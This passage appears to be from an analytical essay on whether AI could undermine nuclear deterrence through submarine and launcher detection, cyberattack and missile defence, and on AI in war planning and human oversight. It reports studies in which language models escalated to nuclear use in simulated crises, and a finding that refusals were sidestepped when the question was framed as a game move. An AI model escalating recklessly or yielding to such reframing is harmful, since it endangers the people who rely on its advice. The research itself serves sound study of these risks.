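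Drones and missiles would probably benefit sooner, because factories can make large numbers of identical parts and test finished weapons one at a time. The same applies to the millions of missile interceptors that Aschenbrenner describes, whether or not they could stop a nuclear attack. A state that wanted them would first have to expand its mines, power stations and factories, and rivals could see much of this construction by satellite.

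## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear rival

A state with superintelligence could dominate other nuclear powers only if it could take away their second-strike capability, which is their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to attempt this. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons, stop the order to retaliate from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles the rival launched. A real attack would probably combine the three, because success in one could make up for failures in another.

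Govind Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could make this combination work. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) sets out his technical case, and the AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives a shorter version. A "counterforce" strike is aimed at weapons rather than cities. James Fearon disagrees in Kreps and colleagues' collection, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly side with Fearon. They all rely on public information, and governments keep secret much of what they know about finding submarines.

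### What an attacker would have to destroy

Nuclear powers spread their weapons among different kinds of launcher so that no single method of attack can destroy them all. The United States has missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Submarines and trucks survive by hiding. Satellites can see silos, but only a very close hit will destroy one.

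In peacetime much of this force isn't hidden. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most countries have only some of their missile submarines at sea. A surprise attacker might therefore have to find only a handful of submarines, though it would also have to hit everything else before the rival could launch. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten. Pimpale doubts that leaders could assess a warning and order retaliation that quickly.

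Some governments might fire before the incoming warheads landed, a policy called launch on warning. An American official said in 1997 that the United States would wait for detonations before firing back. Russia and China appear to be moving towards launching earlier. A government that feared an attack could also send more submarines to sea and disperse its missile trucks, which would make disarming it much harder in a crisis than on an ordinary day.

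### Finding submarines

Seawater absorbs radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean is noisy and engineers have made submarines very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals. A faint sound, a small magnetic disturbance and a slight wake in a satellite image might together reveal a submarine even if none of them would alone, and underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale concedes that no single sensor would be enough. A submarine's magnetic signal is only an eighth as strong at twice the distance. Lasers on satellites might detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or sea ice.

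He is more hopeful about the combination, because most of the remaining work is in software. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years. His main doubt is whether AI could speed up the mass production of satellites and drones as much as their design.

The defender could run its submarines deeper and slower, jam the sensors, or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines near home, where their own forces can hunt anything that follows. Fearon repeats a suggestion that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

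Winter-Levy cites a study of such measures and countermeasures by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale replies that this may be right in general, but AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

During the Cold War, the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines for a time. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed. Pimpale quotes an American fleet commander from the mid-1980s who said he had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were and had attack submarines following those at sea. Winter-Levy accepts that the United States had this ability, but says it was never good enough for a disarming first strike. The United States has probably lost it since. The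 history supports Pimpale's claim that a defender can be vulnerable for years before it adapts, but the United States did not use its advantage to attack.

### Finding mobile launchers

A missile on a truck is easier to detect than a submarine. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them all. Russia and China show their launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train the software on. Winter-Levy explains that AI would not have to locate each truck exactly. In most public models, the attacker destroys the whole area where a launcher might be, so shrinking that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

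Pimpale thinks a large enough network of radar satellites could track trucks across an entire country, even without better AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028.

Defenders could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting or metal mesh, building decoy trucks, and keeping real ones in tunnels. Pimpale agrees that a government could do most of this within months. He argues that the attacker would then develop better sensors and force the defender into increasingly expensive shelters, until its trucks were no longer a cheap force that could go anywhere. But he admits that many launchers might survive in such shelters.

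Even excellent detection can leave the attacker with poor odds. Suppose a rival has ten hidden launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one:

chance of finding all ten = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten launchers, and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one it found, its chance of destroying all ten would be only 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding all ten, it would need a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each.

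This calculation assumes that missing one launcher doesn't change the chance of missing another. AI could break that assumption by learning from one launcher how crews choose their hiding places, which would make the others easier to find. So could a new kind of camouflage that fooled the attacker's software at every site. In the extreme case, the attacker would find all ten launchers 95 per cent of the time, rather than 60 per cent, and none of them 5 per cent of the time. A failure would then leave it facing ten launchers instead of one or two. Hiding the launchers in several different ways would make it less likely that one discovery exposed them all.

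### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker could leave some weapons intact if it kept the order to fire from reaching their crews. The American command system has more than 150 parts, according to Lalwani, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or, more plausibly, hack into the system's networks. She and Winter-Levy are less certain about cyberattack than about any other part of the problem, because outsiders know so little about these networks and AI could help both attackers and defenders.

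Fearon expects governments to respond by isolating their nuclear networks more strictly from other computers (air-gapping). For messages that have to travel by radio, they could add random codes printed on paper, which no hacker could steal from a computer. But isolation isn't perfect. Pimpale points to Stuxnet, malware that reached isolated computers in Iran's nuclear programme.

After breaking into the rival's network, intruders would have to stay hidden until the day of the attack. They could not test their malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the reliability of a test on a copy would depend on how well they knew the original. If the rival found the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and put its forces on alert.

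Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. Fearon notes that engineers would eventually restore the system, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before then. Pimpale also expects only a delay from hacking and jamming. He thinks an attacker could hold up orders to submarines and trucks, but that a prepared country could still reach its silos through many buried cables. By his rough guess, killing the rival's leaders might add about ten minutes, but it would also remove the people who could surrender.

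Governments have planned for their nuclear forces losing contact with leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Winter-Levy describes Russia's Perimeter, or "dead hand", system as designed to retaliate automatically, while Pimpale says it passes the decision to officers in a bunker. Either way, cutting off a country's leaders might cause the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

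### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Pimpale considers missile defence the part that makes the whole plan viable, because the attacker will probably miss something. Today's defences could not do the job. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and he puts each one's chance of hitting a warhead at 55 per cent. If it fires four at each warhead:

chance that all four miss = 0.45⁴ ≈ 4 per cent

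If four interceptors were fired at each warhead, about 4 of every 100 warheads would get through. Defending against 100 warheads this way would take 400 interceptors. The present 44 are enough for only 11 warheads, far fewer than a single submarine can carry, and there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of those 11 would get through.

Here too, it matters whether the interceptors fail independently. If all four mistook the same decoy for the warhead, they would be no better than one, and 45 of 100 warheads would get through. AI could improve the odds by using each miss to correct the next shot, or by distinguishing warheads from decoys more reliably. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of success, four independent shots would let through only about one warhead in 600. The rival might respond by changing its decoys.

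Winter-Levy thinks the side launching the missiles has most of the advantages. It can choose the direction of attack, fire many missiles at once and add decoys that cost much less than interceptors. AI would need good data on those decoys, and a rival could use its missile tests to mislead. He says the United States is discussing a defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

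Pimpale proposes a different design, in which much cheaper interceptors on the ground would each carry several devices for hitting warheads, and lasers would help identify decoys. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be ready to hit missiles soon after launch, before the missiles could release their warheads. His shorter article gives the number as "tens of thousands". For comparison, he says about 10,000 Starlink communications satellites are in orbit today.

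So many orbiting interceptors are needed because they keep moving around the Earth, and only a few are close enough when a missile takes off. Pimpale uses a ratio of 10,000 interceptors for every missile fired from the same place in quick succession, so 100,000 could stop ten. By his figures, a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles. A fully loaded one could fire ten more than the orbiting interceptors could stop, and ground interceptors would have to stop the warheads from those ten.

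He puts the cost of an orbital layer of 100,000 one-tonne interceptors at about $20 billion, half for building them and half for launching them. This assumes that the launch price will fall from about $1,600 per kilogram today to $100, and that AI will reduce the price of each interceptor to $100,000. At today's launch price and $1 million per interceptor, which is close to an inflation-adjusted American estimate from the 1980s, the cost would be $260 billion. A superpower could afford that over several years. Building 100,000 interceptors may be harder than paying for them, because no country has ever built that many spacecraft.

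Pimpale thinks this system could stop a few dozen missiles after a first strike had destroyed the rest of a Russian or American arsenal, and that building it would take three to five years. He doesn't claim that it could stop an intact arsenal.

Fearon objects that a country can deliver a nuclear weapon without a ballistic missile. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a rival could turn to undersea drones or hide weapons inside the attacker's territory in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Pimpale thinks sonar near coastal cities could detect such a torpedo, and that each hidden bomb would add to the risk of discovery. But a few of these weapons are enough to deter an attack if the attacker doubts that it has found them all.

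### The case that AI would change the balance

Pimpale's forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence. He imagines the mid-2030s, when AI can do most programming and routine office work but still needs people to run experiments and build things. He thinks only the United States and China could use such AI to disarm a rival. He estimates that either country would need two to five years to gain that ability once it had a sufficient lead in AI.

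His main argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy because the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense. The country behind in AI could build more missiles, but each would cost it more than its rival paid to stop it.

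Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold reduction comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, which he discusses in the AI Frontiers article. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. AI might do much of this work. But even if both costs disappeared, 31 to 51 per cent of the spending would remain, whereas a tenfold reduction would leave only 10 per cent. Pimpale adds that suppliers would become cheaper too. For example, a device that helps satellites find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Costs would fall tenfold only if this were true of most parts and the factories also became cheaper to run.

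The comparison also leaves out decoys. If a rival could make a convincing decoy for $10,000, a $100,000 interceptor would again cost ten times as much as its target. Pimpale's plan therefore depends on lasers being able to identify decoys, and no country has yet used such lasers in a working missile defence.

### Fearon's reasons for doubt

Fearon argues that if people may imagine any power for AI that the laws of physics allow, they can answer every countermeasure by imagining a still more powerful AI, and the debate never ends. He accepts, for example, that isolated networks are no defence if an AI can brainwash the officers who run them, but says a country with that ability would pose such large problems that nuclear weapons might not be among the five most important. He instead asks what even a very capable system, including a superintelligence, would struggle to do.

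His central reason is the complexity of a disarming first strike, which would require thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as planned at nearly the same moment. If the strike had 1,000 essential and independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. Planners could add backups for many steps, but each backup would also need to be coordinated.

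No country could realistically test a plan to disarm a nuclear rival, because it could not practise destroying the rival's real forces. Engineers can correct faults in other complex systems, such as air traffic control, because they can watch them operate every day. An AI could run millions of simulations and report a 99 per cent chance of success, but every simulation would contain assumptions about the rival's secret plans and equipment. If one of those assumptions were wrong, running more simulations would not correct it.

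The defender can add to this uncertainty without equally good AI by building more decoys and making some decisions at random. If a crew chooses among 20 shelters by rolling a 20-sided die, studying the crew's habits won't give an attacker better than a one-in-20 chance of predicting the choice. But a satellite can still watch the truck drive into its shelter, so random movement works best together with concealment.

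Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be a problem no computer could solve, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fearon is also more cautious. He thinks AI is unlikely to give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected forces, but he doesn't call it impossible.

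Pimpale answers that the attack doesn't have to be perfect if missile defence can stop the missiles that are left. This is a good reply to the objection that one missed submarine must defeat the plan, but a weaker one to the problem of testing, because the missile defence would also be extremely complex and nobody could test it against a real attack by dozens of missiles.

### Speed and secrecy

Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than other countries can adapt. If it does, countries may have periods when their deterrents are weak. He and Lalwani concede that this danger would be greater if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Armed forces would still need time to test the new systems and revise their plans, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani say such rapid progress could change their conclusion.

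Rivals might also fail to notice some improvements. If an intelligence agency used better AI to analyse images it already had, its rivals might not realise that their missile trucks were no longer hidden. They would have much more warning of new sensors across the oceans or a huge missile defence.

Pimpale's plan needs both surprise and a strong missile defence, which are hard to have at the same time. A strike is easiest in peacetime, when the rival suspects nothing and keeps most of its weapons in known places. The missile defence has to catch what the strike misses, but Pimpale accepts that nobody could disguise 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival that saw them going up would have years to send its submarines to sea, disperse its trucks and build more missiles, unless AI sped up the interceptors' construction as well as their design.

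Countries already respond to much smaller threats. China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites, and may have 1,000 by 2030. It has also built satellites and radars that would let it launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Pimpale argues that a country with better AI could keep finding new ways around such measures. But the defender's measures are often simpler, and the defender needs only some of them to work.

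The defender's precautions could be dangerous too. Winter-Levy warns that trucks driving faster to avoid detection would have more accidents. Commanders authorized to launch on their own would be harder for an enemy to cut off, but they could start a war by mistake. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

### Threatening a strike instead of carrying one out

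A state might gain more by announcing that it could disarm a rival than by doing it. Pimpale thinks a rival that believed it had no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in without a fight. No one would die, and the leading state would not have to keep its preparations secret. But the rival would know what it faced and could work on countermeasures. In his AI Frontiers article, he suggests that such leverage could reshape world politics even if nobody used a nuclear weapon.

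Fearon doubts that conventional superiority gives much leverage over a nuclear power. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's leader, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him. But he might give way if he believed that he could not launch his missiles.

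To use the threat, the leading state would have to convince its rival that it could carry out the strike, and that it would. The first is difficult without a realistic test. A rival might see new satellites and successful interceptor trials and still believe that a few of its submarines would survive. The second is difficult because the rival would know that the leading state could lose several of its own cities if the strike failed.

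The threat might therefore work for small demands but not for large ones. Suppose a rival's leaders see a 50 per cent chance that the other state can disarm them and a 10 per cent chance that it would try if they refused a demand. They then face a 5 per cent chance of losing their nuclear forces. They might give up a disputed reef to avoid that, but probably not their government or their independence. A state that could win only small concessions would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

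### How much damage an attacker would accept

Whether a strike counts as successful depends partly on how much retaliation the attacker is willing to accept. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. One, more common among academics, holds that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The other, which has long influenced American policy, aims to limit the damage, because its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

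Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them. The rival fires the other 30, and the attacker fires four interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping its target, an average of 1.2 warheads get through, and there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one does. If the first strike had destroyed 99 per cent, leaving three warheads, the chance would still be 12 per cent.

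In peacetime, a leader would weigh that risk against doing nothing, which might lead to no nuclear attack at all. In a war, the same leader might believe that the rival was about to launch all 300. A strike that looked reckless in peacetime could then look like the less terrible choice, even with the same odds. Fearon therefore considers a planned attack unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

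Leaders might also care how many people a disarming strike would kill. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that fallout from a nuclear attack on American missile silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads and reduce the deaths to tens of thousands. He fears this would make leaders more willing to consider a strike. His estimate doesn't include deaths from any retaliation, which could again run into the millions.

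The attacker would also have to be sure of its own information. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if he did, he would have to risk launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads based on information that nobody could fully check. An advantage that lasted only a few months might end before he was willing to act on it. However, a rival could not count on every future president or party secretary to be cautious.

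## Whether AI planning would win wars

Better planning might let a state win a limited war against a nuclear rival it can't disarm, or conquer a country that has no nuclear weapons. Because better planning would use the forces a state already has, it could bring an advantage years before any new weapon was ready. The size of that advantage depends on how much planning affects the outcome of a war.

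### Where superhuman ability would help

Commanders have to read intelligence, predict what the enemy will do, come up with plans, choose one and adjust it once the fighting starts. AI's clearest advantage is in reading intelligence, much of which analysts never have time to examine. A superintelligence might notice that fuel deliveries to three distant depots had risen in the same week, and infer where an attack would come. But the enemy can plant false evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary on military AI, describes Chinese war games that prepare for battles in which each side's AI tries to deceive the other's.

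The board game Diplomacy offers some evidence that AI can predict opponents who hide their intentions. Seven players negotiate in private, move at the same time and often break their promises. In 2022 Cicero, a system from the technology company Meta, played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. It had learned from tens of thousands of earlier games on the same map with the same rules, but a general has far fewer examples of how an enemy leader behaves in war.

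AI can also generate plans quickly and follow each one further ahead. A trap that closes at the sixth decision, like the one Pruet and colleagues describe, works only if the planner predicts all six steps correctly. If each prediction has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 53 per cent. Raising the accuracy of each prediction to 98 per cent raises that chance to 89 per cent, so a modest gain in accuracy makes long plans much more reliable. But even at 98 per cent, the chance of predicting 20 steps correctly is only 67 per cent. Chess programs can look much further ahead because the rules fix the result of every move.

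Superhuman ability would help less with choosing a plan, because the choice depends partly on what a government values. An AI might estimate that one plan would take a city in a week with 5,000 dead and another in a month with 1,000 dead, but leaders would still have to decide which was better. AI's main advantage in adjusting a plan would be speed. A staff that revised its orders in seconds could act before the enemy had responded to the previous ones, although its troops and supplies would still move at the same speed.

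### The limits of genius

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that people overestimate what a brilliant military planner could achieve. One reason is that armies learn to be unpredictable. Missile crews, for example, can choose their shelters at random. An AI can still exploit a habit, but the gain may be small. If an attacker can use any of three valleys and the defender blocks one at random, the attacker has a two-in-three chance of finding an open valley. If the defender instead blocks the northern valley half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, an AI that detected this habit could raise the attacker's chance only to three in four.

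Even the most admired war plans were gambles. In 1940 Germany deceived France and Britain about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. Weisiger points out that if the Allied generals had seen through the deception sooner, they could have encircled the German army. A superintelligence might have found the same plan and estimated the odds better, but it could not have removed the risk.

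Good defences also limit what planning can do. Modern armies spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, and they use their firepower to destroy any large force that gathers to break through. An AI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects the losses would still be heavy. Defenders could use AI too, and he thinks it would make well-supplied positions even harder to take.

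An AI planner that is better than humans on average may still have weaknesses that an enemy can find. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program stronger than any human player, using a simple weakness that another computer program had discovered. Pelrine's side had been able to practise against the program beforehand. A military could try to prevent such practice by keeping its AI secret, but the enemy would still learn from each battle.

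Weisiger thinks speed could matter more than genius. Drones that react faster than people might overwhelm a local defence, and constant surveillance might leave defenders with nowhere to hide. But he expects the enemy to respond, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. The faster side would also lose equipment and have to replace it. An army that loses 1,000 drones a day and receives 600 will use up a stock of 20,000 in 50 days, however well its AI directs them.

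Weisiger's case is strongest for wars between advanced militaries. He accepts that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that are unprepared for modern war would grow. A superintelligence would probably notice and exploit mistakes like Iraq's in the 1991 Gulf War more often than human officers do. He also discusses AGI rather than a far more capable superintelligence, which might devise new methods faster than an enemy could respond.

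A government may win battles without getting the political result it wants. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and not because it lacked military strength. He doubts that AI-written propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests, and thinks it could strengthen nationalist resistance if people suspected it came from a foreign AI.

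### The US Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began DASH, a series of experiments that compared AI programs with human planners. The participants had to decide how to use the available aircraft and weapons against a set of targets. Officials said that in one trial people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all the AI's plans were workable, since a plan could, for example, rely on a sensor unsuited to the weather.

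The Air Force later reported much better results. In the third experiment, it judged 97 per cent of the best AI system's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made, which took them about 19 minutes. The Air Force was also developing the technology, and the comparison excludes the other AI systems it tested.

The trials are good evidence that AI can help with short, well-defined planning problems, but they don't show that it can win a campaign. Experts assessed the plans, but no one tested them against an opponent. AI may also save less time than it appears to, because people have to check its plans. If an officer needs five minutes per plan, checking ten plans takes 50 minutes, longer than people needed to write three of their own.

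### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in total. All three are older than the leading models of late 2026.

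On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had chosen. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

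The models often predicted one another well but sometimes failed at the decisive moment. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate overall. But on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when Claude was close to total victory, it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear attack on Claude's cities and won. Gemini twice made a similar mistake, once after noting that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack.

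Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a general who had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have been misled about the advice it would give in an urgent crisis.

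### What the 95 per cent figure means

AI Frontiers' commentary reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is a share of games, not of decisions, and Payne uses it in two ways. In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. He also writes that there was "tactical nuclear use", meaning limited strikes, mostly on military targets, in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne.

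The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond signals. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards as nuclear use, although two of the higher actions are only threats to attack cities. He mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be somewhat lower than 95 per cent.

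The share of decisions was much lower. One of Payne's tallies, which leaves out the last turn of each game, lists 28 actions at this level, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Some of the most extreme moves took place in those last turns, but even if every move in those turns had been nuclear, the share would be about 11 per cent.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario where both players were told that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the game's accident rule turned it into all-out war. Accidents could only make a nuclear move more aggressive. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this part of the design.

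Other rules encouraged escalation too. A threat to destroy cities gained little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. No model chose any of the eight concessions, such as withdrawing troops or proposing a ceasefire, but conceding would usually have lost it territory. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved differently under these rules.

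### Critics and comparisons with people

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games are meant to study human judgment, so games between language models reveal little about how human leaders would act. They are not surprised that the models escalated. The best-known books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. Models learn from these books and public statements, but not from the private meetings in which officials express their doubts.

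This is a good reason not to treat Payne's games as forecasts of a real crisis, but the models' tendencies would still matter if officials used them for advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already used such models to inform human strategists. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, a more intelligent model might not give more cautious advice unless its developers also changed what it learned from.

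How researchers ask a question can also affect the answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may differ from the advice it would give a president, and its refusal to discuss a real strike may be easy to get around.

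In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models, using one at a time to control eight fictional countries over 14 turns. All five also showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that companies give models before release. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

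The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models simulated teams of such experts. The people and the models broadly agreed, but the models tended to be more aggressive and changed their choices more when details of the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players it was simulating were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its decisions. A planner with that weakness would have trouble predicting an unusual enemy leader, although newer models may do better.

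### AI in the 2026 strikes on Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides evidence from real combat, though mostly about finding targets rather than planning a campaign. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects, both their own forces and possible targets, and to divide the targets among thousands of strikes. It reports that US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes.

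The US military has boasted that AI tools dramatically increased the rate of its strikes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*, but the article gives no figures. The number of targets doesn't prove that AI made this pace possible either. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition hit almost 20,000 aim points in about a month without today's AI, according to an Air Force count, although one target can have several aim points.

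The military's claim about speed is also not evidence that AI made better choices, because a count of strikes doesn't measure mistakes. To measure accuracy, investigators would need to know how many targets AI proposed, how many of those targets people rejected, and how many of the rest turned out to be civilian or already destroyed. They would then have to compare these numbers with the results of human analysts working without AI.

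Iran adapted, as Weisiger's argument would predict. It used AI in its own targeting and tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find them. AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that called this cycle a "90-second war", repeated over several months. Fast targeting let the United States destroy much of what it found but did not stop Iran from fighting back.

### When approval becomes a formality

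Some weapons attack without human approval, but in most operations an officer still has to approve an AI's proposals. Careful review would have been possible at the pace of targeting in Iran. Spending half an hour on each of 10,000 targets over four weeks would have taken about 22 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. But when a missile launcher will be gone in 90 seconds, there is no time for such a review, however many officers there are.

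Review is also difficult when the AI is better than the reviewer. Suppose an AI correctly judges 98 per cent of proposed attacks, an officer correctly judges 85 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 90 per cent of the time. An officer who always overruled it would make many more errors than one who always deferred. Deferring would therefore be reasonable, but the officer would then catch none of the AI's mistakes.

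A superintelligent plan could be even harder to assess, because people might not be able to tell a brilliant move from a blunder. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for an error, but it won the game. Two games later it made real errors and lost. A general might face the same uncertainty if an AI recommended abandoning a strong position, with thousands of lives at risk.

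People also tend to trust machines more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders have little time and unclear information. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects this trust to change over time. Users may trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it has improved, until they learn from experience how reliable it is. They would have little chance to learn this about a superintelligent war planner, because major wars are rare and each is different.

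A human check can work when the person has knowledge the machine lacks. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with so few missiles. An officer who can't judge a whole campaign plan may still be able to check whether a building is a hospital, or whether an attack would threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. A second AI could examine the rest of the plan, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

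### Promises about nuclear launches

France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Horowitz's list does not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

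These commitments are weaker than they may sound. Shanahan points out that the agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding. In a 2022 working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, but did not mention AI. An early draft of the American-led declaration on responsible military AI contained similar language, but the final version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

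Leaders may keep these promises anyway, because they want to make such decisions themselves. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that neither elected politicians nor dictators would hand over the most important decision of their lives to AI. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned AI for nuclear decisions. Shanahan likewise sees no evidence that any nuclear power intends to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures.

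Fear of a surprise attack could change this. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. If a rival's AI seemed able to find its submarines and mobile launchers, a government might automate more of its response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could add to the pressure to automate, because they could leave leaders less than ten minutes to verify an attack and respond, according to AI Frontiers.

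A promise that only a person can order a launch also doesn't settle how AI may influence that person. For example, an AI might misidentify a convoy, a second program might include the convoy in a summary of enemy movements, and an officer might use the summary to brief the president. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options. But he warns that AI can also affect nuclear decisions through ordinary sensors, intelligence systems and conventional weapons, and that the people making those decisions may not know AI was involved.

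## AI control of lethal drones

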